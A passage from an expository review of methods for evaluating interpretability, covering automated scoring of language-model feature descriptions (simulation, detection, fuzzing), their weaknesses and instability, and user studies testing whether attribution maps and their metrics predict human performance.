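They then scored over 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units (r = −0.54). In an exploratory test, SAE features were not systematically easier to interpret than the original units. These results assume that the score works as well for hundreds of other models as it did for the nine that people had judged.

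### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

For language models, the explanation is usually a written description, and another language model does the predicting. The method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then read each description and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations âᵢ and the true activations aᵢ over all tokens:

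r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(âᵢ − m) / √[Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (âᵢ − m)²]

where ā is the average true activation and m the average prediction. Suppose a feature responds to the football position "tight end". (The numbers are made up.)

| | The | Patriots | tight | end | scored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "the tight end position" | 0 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
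| Predicted from "American football" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0.40 |

More than 1,000 of GPT-4's descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and people wrote better ones. OpenAI also warned that a description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain what the neuron does. A neuron that responds to periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. A high simulation score therefore doesn't show that changing the neuron will have the effect its description suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examines this problem.

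Simulation takes a lot of compute, and researchers have mostly calculated simulation scores on texts that activate the feature. This favors descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" would score well on texts that activate this feature, because "stop" usually follows one of those words there, and only testing on other texts would show that the description is too broad.

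Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two cheaper tests that include texts on which the feature is inactive. In detection, a language model reads the description and a text, and says whether the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are also marked, and the language model says whether the marked tokens fit the description. Both can be scored by balanced accuracy:

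½ × (share of active texts answered "yes" + share of inactive texts answered "no")

For the tight end feature, the right answer to "The Patriots «tight end» scored" is "yes" in both tests. The right answer to "The «quarterback» threw long" is "no", but a scorer given only the description "American football" would probably answer "yes". If it answered "yes" to all ten active texts and to four of ten inactive ones, its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8.

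Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters didn't use the descriptions for any other task.

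The same description can score well on one of the three measures and poorly on another. One description, of web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily tell that a marked link fits the description, but the description doesn't specify which part of the link activates the feature. Another description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about where the word had to appear. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

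### Random networks can score as well as trained ones

If a high score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned, features from an untrained network should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on activations from the trained models and from versions with random parameters, then had a Llama model describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

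In the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's input to the model with fresh random noise, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

A random network still responds to the same word in similar ways, so an SAE can find features that are active on one particular word. A language model can describe such a feature correctly and predict when it will be active. The high scores are not mistakes, then, but they measure whether the description fits the feature, not whether the feature reflects anything the network learned. In the same way, an untrained image model scored above chance on the Machine Interpretability Score, apparently because many of its units responded to color. (Paulo and colleagues did find low fuzzing scores,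 around 0.55, for a random baseline, but there it was the SAE that had random parameters.)

Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart with a different measure. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, which suggests that features became more abstract. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found learned features in trained models, not that SAEs fail to find them.

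An average score can also hide which features are described well. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features contributing most to the total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the others. Each SAE had thousands of features, but the ten most frequently active typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. An average that counts every feature equally gives these ten almost no weight.

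### The pipeline can matter more than the SAE

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs, but the scores also depend on how the descriptions were written and tested. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that responded to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". When the language model writing the description saw only the texts that activated the feature most, its description mentioned only buffers, and the fuzzing score was 0.80. When the model saw examples from the full range of activation strengths, it included the other words and the score rose to 0.95. For a feature about food, the same change made the description very vague, and the score fell from 0.89 to 0.57.

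van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices matter. They scored about 250 features in each experiment, using SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples from it, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. For every score and both models, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%.

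They also calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, and a value near 0 means the differences between features are mostly noise. The table shows results for Pythia, then Apertus.

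| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed. This is worrying because fuzzing had matched human ratings best, and Heap and colleagues relied mainly on it.

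Some of the differences in scores between collections of texts may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code than in Wikipedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general text, and a new random draw from the same collection should not change how interpretable a feature is.

The instability matters most to someone choosing individual features to study. With simulation and detection, the ten best features from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance. Averages over many features were steadier, because lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel out. But comparing averages between papers is still risky if they used different texts or description writers. When the researchers compared SAE designs using the same pipeline, most differences were small, and the design that did better on one score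 often did worse on another.

### Correct answers without the description

How researchers build the test questions can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The main sample covered 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 test runs. Each run typically had 20 active texts and five inactive ones. The website stores the scorers' answers but not which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the scoring code.

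In active texts, the code marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In each inactive text, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens per active text, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30% threshold, so inactive texts have more marks on average (3.6) than active texts (1.9).

A simple rule can exploit this by answering "no" if a text has exactly n marks and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every active text had one mark and every inactive text had two, so the rule got all 25 right. Across all runs, its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

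The comparison favors the rule because Chen gave it n, which the language models didn't have. Another rule used only the marks visible in a run and answered "yes" if a text had fewer marks than the run's maximum. It scored 0.905. On 500 new features, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. A sample of 27 runs on a Gemma model was too small to show whether this second rule beat the language models.

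Simulation has a similar weakness when each text is centered on its most active token. On Neuronpedia's 17-token texts, always predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others gave an average correlation of 0.732.

### What the shortcuts do and do not undermine

Although a shortcut existed, neither of the two main language-model scorers seemed to rely on the number of marks. When Chen gave the inactive texts the same pattern of marks as the active ones, the simple rules' accuracy fell to chance, but a rerun Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two main scorers, was less likely to accept active texts whose middle token was unmarked, so it may have used position as a clue.

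Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. In a test planned in advance, a commercial model called Jev scored descriptions of 49 features, once on Neuronpedia's texts and once on ordinary web text cut at random positions. The two rankings were fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73), and Chen found no evidence that the position clue had distorted the order. Chen also added an artificial clue to check whether the test could detect a distortion, but the clue barely changed the ranking, so it is unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

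On the ordinary text, real descriptions led to much higher scores than shuffled ones, which belonged to other features. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both models therefore used information from the descriptions.

Chen proposes a rule for reporting these scores. Let S be the best score that any rule in a list chosen beforehand achieves on the same questions without using the description. A score counts as evidence about the description only if

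score with the real description > S, and score with a shuffled description ≤ S

Neuronpedia's fuzzing score fails the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev passes on the ordinary text, where the best fixed-position rule scored 0.015, but the shuffled descriptions passed the second condition by only 0.002. An evaluator should therefore allow for sampling error when applying the rule.

Chen also recommends cutting texts at random positions, marking inactive texts in the same way as active ones, and reporting how much of a simulation score comes from predictions within texts. A simulator can score well by recognizing which texts activate a feature, even if it can't tell which tokens do. The two parts add up as follows:

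r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of variation in the true and predicted activations that lie between texts. For 400 of the neurons OpenAI had studied, predicting each text's true average activation for every token would score 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. By contrast, most of Jev's 0.331 on ordinary text came from within texts (0.285).

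These checks would not detect the problem that Heap and colleagues found, because an accurate description of a feature in a random network could pass all of them. A claim about what a network has learned therefore also needs a comparison with a random network.

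## Checking an automatic metric against human results

A metric can measure a real property of an explanation and still poorly predict whether the explanation helps people. To validate a metric, an evaluator first checks that it gives consistent results, then tests whether explanations with better scores help people more. Even if they do, another property of those explanations could be the cause, so the evaluator also needs an experiment that changes only the property the metric is meant to measure.

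### Reliability

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) borrows reliability checks from psychological testing. An evaluator can calculate the metric twice for the same explanations and correlate the results, or compare results from different subsets of the data. If people do the scoring, the evaluator should also measure how closely their scores agree.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ran similar checks on metrics that remove pixels. They applied four attribution methods and an edge detector to a classifier of small photos, and tested whether each metric ranked the five in the same order for every photo. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

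α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is how much the rankings disagree and Dₑ is how much they would disagree by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for a metric that replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average color. When the researchers used random colors instead, it fell to 0.22.

A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is flawed, because one method may be more faithful for frogs and another for ships. It does mean that the best method on average may not give the best map for a particular photo. A stronger sign of a problem with the metric is that removing the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed the order of the methods, although it should favor the same ones as removing the highest-ranked first. It also gave one of the best scores to the edge detector, which doesn't use the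 classifier.

Tomsett and colleagues tested only one classifier, but other researchers have found similar disagreements. In *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that interpret documents, two of the faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others.

Unreliable measurements also hide real relationships. If reliability is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same thing, then

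observed correlation = true correlation × √(metric's reliability × human results' reliability)

If the metric has a reliability of 0.5 and the human results have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect relationship between them would produce an observed correlation of only 0.55. Evaluators should therefore check the reliability of the human results too, for example by comparing two random halves of the participants.

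### How many methods to compare

A common way to validate a metric is to rank several explanation methods by their scores, rank them again by how well people perform with them, and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of methods and dᵢ is the difference between method i's two ranks. Three methods have only six possible orders, so two unrelated rankings agree perfectly one time in six.

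The table shows the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test, which can detect either agreement or reversal. The values for four to ten methods come from the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman’s Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, and the value for 20 comes from a University of Washington table.

| Methods | Chance that unrelated rankings agree perfectly | Correlation needed |
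|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 6 | Impossible |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 1 in 5,040 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.65 |
| 20 | Almost zero | 0.45 |

With six methods, swapping two separate pairs of neighbors in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.886, which is just significant, but swapping a third pair lowers it to 0.829, which is not significant.

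Failing to find a correlation is also weak evidence that none exists when there are few methods. If the observed correlation across ten methods is zero, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.63 to 0.63.

Including a very bad method can make a useless metric look good. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) describes this problem in machine translation, where researchers also compare automatic metrics with human judgments. The numbers below are made up.

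| | Metric (higher is better) | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.60 | 72% |
| Method B | 0.62 | 70% |
| Method C | 0.64 | 71% |
| Method D | 0.66 | 69% |
| Random explanations | 0.20 | 50% |

Across all five rows, the Pearson correlation is 0.97. Without the random explanations it is −0.80, so someone who used the metric to choose among the real methods would pick the worst one. The diagnosticity test by Chan and colleagues, which relies on random explanations, has the same weakness.

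Researchers can get more data points by correlating scores across individual explanations instead of across methods, but this doesn't show which method is better. A photo of one large object, for example, may be easy for people to judge and also easy for an attribution map to highlight correctly. The metric would then correlate with people's accuracy because some photos are easier than others.

It also matters which human result a metric is checked against. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automatic metrics were only weakly related to people's ratings of explanations, that the relationship depended on the dataset, and that combining metrics didn't reliably help. But the study used ratings, so the metrics might still predict how well people perform a task.

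### Recognizing faces from a few pixels

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, asked 62 people whether faces looked angry or happy. The researchers showed only the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, increasing the share from 5% to 60% in ten steps. They compared three methods: the plain gradient; layerwise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network layer by layer; and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive contributions.

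People were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. The researchers also measured how well the classifier performed on the partly hidden photos, but this automatic metric produced no stable ranking.

The people in this study were recognizing emotions, not predicting the classifier's output. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, which may make a face as easy to read as a line drawing, whatever the classifier relies on. The classifier was also poor, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which a perfect classifier gets 1) of just 0.59, according to a longer version of the paper, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019). A faithful explanation of such a classifier might highlight parts of the face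 that reveal little about emotion. The study therefore shows that people and this classifier needed different pixels, but not that faithful explanations fail to help people understand a model.

The longer version also reports that people repeated the classifier's mistakes more often with guided backpropagation, and interprets this as a bias toward the algorithm. A simpler reason may be that people had more chances to be wrong as well as right, because they chose "I don't know" less often with guided backpropagation. With only two emotions to choose from, any wrong answer about a face the classifier got wrong matches the classifier's answer.

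### Judging whether a label is correct

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured the accuracy of people and a classifier working together. They showed 320 people a photo with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small areas that best support the label. Others saw a map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier, or the three most similar training photos with that label.

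The photos came from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, or from a set of 120 dog breeds. The classifier mislabeled two thirds of them, including a third that the researchers had subtly altered to fool it. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the classifier's label was right.

| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
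| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The researchers then scored the Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation maps with the Pointing Game and two other localization metrics. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the metrics' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. In all other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

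These metrics don't measure faithfulness. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for photos that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the results don't show whether better maps help people notice mistakes. About 30 people tested each method, and each person judged 30 of the 450 photos, so only about two people saw each combination of photo and map. This made the accuracy for a single photo very noisy, which would make even a strong relationship look weak.

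People could often recognize the object themselves, and they judged many labels correctly even when the map missed it. On ImageNet, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, even though one did not use the classifier. The task may have left little room for faithfulness to affect the results.

### Satisfaction, performance and metrics in one study

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions, their performance and automatic metrics for the same explanations. The 166 participants, mostly graduates in information technology, each saw saliency maps from one of three methods. In each of 12 trials, they looked at three photos from one category, such as ostriches, along with the maps for those photos. They estimated what percentage of photos in that category the classifier would label correctly, and predicted whether the classifier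 would be right about each of six new photos.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong predictions about new photos | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
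| Best on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, but guided backpropagation did best on the metrics. Even the two faithfulness metrics in the table rank the methods differently, since guided backpropagation has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score.

Grad-CAM may have had an unfair advantage. The photo was clearly visible behind its maps, faint behind LIME's, and absent behind those from guided backpropagation. The researchers tried to compensate by placing the original photo above every map. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the methods helped.

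Kares and colleagues also tested whether people made better accuracy estimates in trials where the maps had better scores. Of the 21 combinations of metric and method, 12 showed a significant association, but in seven of these, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people using LIME made worse estimates when its insertion scores were better. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for LIME and guided backpropagation, but not for Grad-CAM.

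The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. Everyone saw the same 12 categories, so each metric had only 12 different values per method, however many people took part. The analysis adjusted for differences between people but not for differences between categories. A few categories whose accuracy was unusually hard to estimate could have produced several of these associations.

One of the metrics may also be reversed. Sparseness and entropy are both supposed to measure how concise a map is, but they rank the three methods in opposite orders. If higher sparseness is actually better, seven of the 12 associations, rather than five, go in the expected direction.

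### Changing only the correctness of the explanation

Grad-CAM and LIME differ in how their maps look, how much of the photo they highlight and how faithful they are, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. An experiment can isolate it by making the same explanation more or less faithful. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) did this with 327 people, but measured their trust and perceived understanding, not their performance.

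Baer and colleagues measured how well 200 participants could predict whether an AI would assign a curve to class A or class B. Each curve went up and down at random and contained a hidden peak (class A) or valley (class B) that took up 15% of its length. The random ups and downs were about as large as this peak or valley, so it was hard to find without help.

A heat map showed where to look. In the fully correct version, it covered the hidden peak or valley. In the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the right place. The heat maps otherwise looked alike. They could stay visible during the test without revealing the answer because the location was unrelated to the class. The researchers used a rule they had programmed instead of a real AI, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was.

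Each person saw one version, practiced on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

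Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and a 95% confidence interval from a 14.8-point drop to a 1.7-point gain.

When correctness fell from 70% to 55%, people's accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% correctness, below which further errors make little difference. But people at 70% correctness were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy also fell by a similar amount from 100% to 85% correctness as from 85% to 70% (8.1 points). The results fit a steady decline that stops at chance just as well as they fit a threshold.

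Individual scores varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, some people predicted almost every answer, while others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Even with fully correct explanations, 28 of the 51 people scored below 80%. The heat map showed them where to look, but they still had to discover that peaks and valleys were what mattered. Of the people who scored at least 80% without naming the right pattern, nine described a different one and two reported none. Some participants wrote only about the heat map, not the curve beneath it, so they may not have understood how to use the explanation.

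The study has no group without explanations. People at 55% correctness might have done equally badly with no heat map, or the misplaced one might have distracted them from the right part of the curve. Shifting a single highlighted region is also only one kind of error. Real attribution methods may scatter their errors or repeatedly miss the same feature, which could affect people differently.

### When ratings track performance

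Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, such as whether they understood how the AI worked. At 100% correctness, these ratings had rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 with accuracy. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero. At 55% correctness, 37% of people still agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% at 100%.

Chance partly explains why ratings didn't correlate with accuracy for the two least correct versions. If everyone had guessed on all 20 questions, the standard deviation of accuracy would have been about 11 points. The actual figures were 13.1 and 12.5, so most of the variation was noise, which no rating could predict. This explanation doesn't work as well for the group at 85% correctness, where accuracy varied much more.

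Some ratings predict people's performance better than others. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who gave the explanations higher ratings for explanatory power made smaller errors in a later test (r = −0.32), but satisfaction with the AI agent was almost unrelated to their errors (r = −0.07). An evaluator who wants to use ratings instead of measuring performance therefore has to validate each rating question separately, with explanations of the quality that people will see.

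### Can faithfulness stand in for usefulness?

Colin and colleagues also compared faithfulness scores with people's performance and found no clear link. But the lack of a clear link is not evidence that faithfulness doesn't matter. The metric may be measuring something other than faithfulness, or the methods may be too similar in faithfulness for the difference to affect anyone. People may also be able to do the task without the explanation.

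Baer and colleagues provide better evidence. Their experiment shows that a large loss of faithfulness can make an explanation much less useful when people depend on it. They also cite three earlier experiments in which clearly wrong explanations led people to make worse decisions.

These results still don't justify replacing a user study with a faithfulness score. Many people performed close to chance even with fully correct explanations, and nobody knows whether a small improvement in faithfulness helps at all. It is also unclear how the correctness levels in this experiment correspond to deletion scores or other common metrics, so researchers can't use a method's score to predict how well people will do.

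Baer and colleagues' simulated AI was also always right, so an explanation that was correct about the AI was correct about the task too. But for the classifier that relies on snow, a faithful explanation highlights the snow rather than the features that distinguish wolves from huskies. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of the explanation separately, which would show whether a faithful explanation helps people notice that a model is wrong or leads them to make the same mistake.

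## What happens when the same measure is used on a different task

A metric that has been checked against human results on one task can safely be reused on another without a new study only if the results transfer. Researchers who have tried the same explanations or metrics on several tasks have often got different results. In Hase and Bansal's study, LIME improved people's predictions by 11.3 points on tabular data but by 1.0 on text. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports that some automatic metrics correlated moderately with people's ratings on one dataset (r = 0.37 to 0.52), while none did on another.

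### Six attribution methods on three tasks

Colin and colleagues tested the same six attribution methods on three tasks. They collected data online from 1,150 people and kept the 723 who passed their screening, about 30 for each combination of task and condition. Participants predicted the classifier's output on new photos in three rounds, with the explanations hidden during each test.

In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families. People can't easily tell these leaves apart by shape, so they had to notice finer details such as the veins. In the third, the classifier tried to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. The husky and fox tests contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions.

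The simplest method, Saliency, uses the size of the gradient at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the photo. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the photo, and Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Occlusion covers one square of the photo at a time and records how the output changes. The sixth method is Grad-CAM.

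For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the Utility scores (accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without) in the three rounds are

77.6 / 55.7 = 1.39, 85.7 / 66.2 = 1.29, 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34

and the average is 1.34. The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds, with Utility in parentheses.

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
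| Uninformative map | 58.6% (0.95) | 76.7% (1.02) | 56.1% (0.94) |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| Occlusion | 74.9% (1.22) | 82.6% (1.10) | 55.4% (0.92) |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% (1.20) | 85.0% (1.13) | 55.6% (0.93) |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% (1.15) | 83.4% (1.11) | 58.7% (0.98) |
| Gradient × Input | 65.7% (1.06) | 79.6% (1.05) | 56.7% (0.95) |
| Saliency | 65.6% (1.06) | 84.8% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |

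Saliency tied for worst on huskies and wolves but tied for best on leaves. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no explanation on both tasks. No method helped significantly on foxes, and most scores there were below 1.

Five of the 15 pairs of methods had the same order of Utility scores on huskies as on leaves, seven had the opposite order, and three were tied on one of the tasks. Four of the five pairs that kept their order included Gradient × Input, which did badly on both tasks. The husky results would therefore have helped someone avoid Gradient × Input for leaves, but not choose among the other five methods.

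Some of these reversals may be due to chance. Saliency beat Grad-CAM by only 2.2 points on leaves, and with about 630 answers per group, the standard error of that difference is at least 2 points. But Grad-CAM was 16.9 points ahead on huskies, and chance is unlikely to explain why such a large lead disappeared on leaves.

The sizes of Utility scores are also hard to compare between tasks because the baselines differ. The highest possible score on leaves was 1.33, just below Grad-CAM's score on huskies.

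The three tasks used different classifiers as well as different photos, so the study can't show which difference changed the ranking. Colin and colleagues suspect that some methods suit large features, such as a snowy background, and others suit fine ones, such as leaf veins.

### Looking for a property that predicts usefulness

Colin and colleagues then tested whether some property of the maps could explain the results on all three tasks, and found that faithfulness could not. On the two tasks where explanations helped, some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores. Insertion and a third faithfulness metric predicted usefulness no better. The researchers warn that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may make explanations less useful, but a comparison of six methods is too small to support that.

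They estimated the complexity of each map from how well it could be compressed as a JPEG file. Simpler maps were more useful on the huskies and wolves task, but complexity had no clear relationship with usefulness on the leaves task.

The third property was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. An attribution map that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show what is special about them, which may be a problem if both species have similar ears. The researchers cut out the regions that each method ranked highest and measured their similarity with a program that approximates human judgments. The similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 on huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 on leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 on foxes.

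Colin and colleagues report that high similarity is strongly associated with low Utility, and suggest that attribution maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity. Their published figures give a rank correlation of −0.72 across all 18 combinations of method and task, but −0.99 for huskies and wolves alone and −0.26 for leaves alone. Integrated Gradients helped significantly on leaves with a similarity of 0.41, as high as any method's on foxes. Similarity might help identify tasks where no attribution map will work, but the study included only one such task.

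### Predicting the AI's answer and making a decision

A ranking can also change when people do a different task with the same kind of material. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a proxy task with the decision it stood in for. Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 plates.

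In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people answered the question themselves. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations.

Everyone who saw explanations saw two kinds, each for half of the plates. One showed four plates that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could notice the mistake by comparing the photos.

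| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

People's accuracy on the proxy task did not favor either explanation. But when people made decisions and the AI was wrong, they did 15 points better with explanations that showed similar plates than with explanations that listed ingredients (p = 0.01). Their preferences and trust also reversed between the two tasks. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient explanations, which left them more likely to follow wrong advice.

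Oddly, people gave higher ratings to the explanation that was better for catching errors when they did the proxy task, but to the other explanation when they did the decision task. The match between proxy ratings and error-catching may have been luck, so it doesn't show that proxy ratings are a good guide in general.

Overall accuracy in the decision task did not differ significantly between the explanations, because the AI was usually right. Taken at face value, the figures in the table imply that similar plates would lead to more correct decisions than ingredients if the AI were right less than about 83% of the time, and fewer if it were right more often. Improving the AI could therefore change which explanation is better, even if the task stayed the same.

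In the decision task, people were also more accurate with an explanation of any kind (74%) than with recommendations alone (68%, p = 0.02). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated about 2,000 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw recommendations alone.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited participants separately for the two tasks and paid $2 for one and $5 for the other, so the groups may have differed in more than the task they did. However, they repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results.

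Buçinca and colleagues also gave the decision task to 11 people in person and asked them to think aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suggest that thinking aloud made people pay more attention to the explanations. With so few people, the result could easily be chance, but it raises the possibility that changing the procedure is enough to change which explanation people prefer.

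### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

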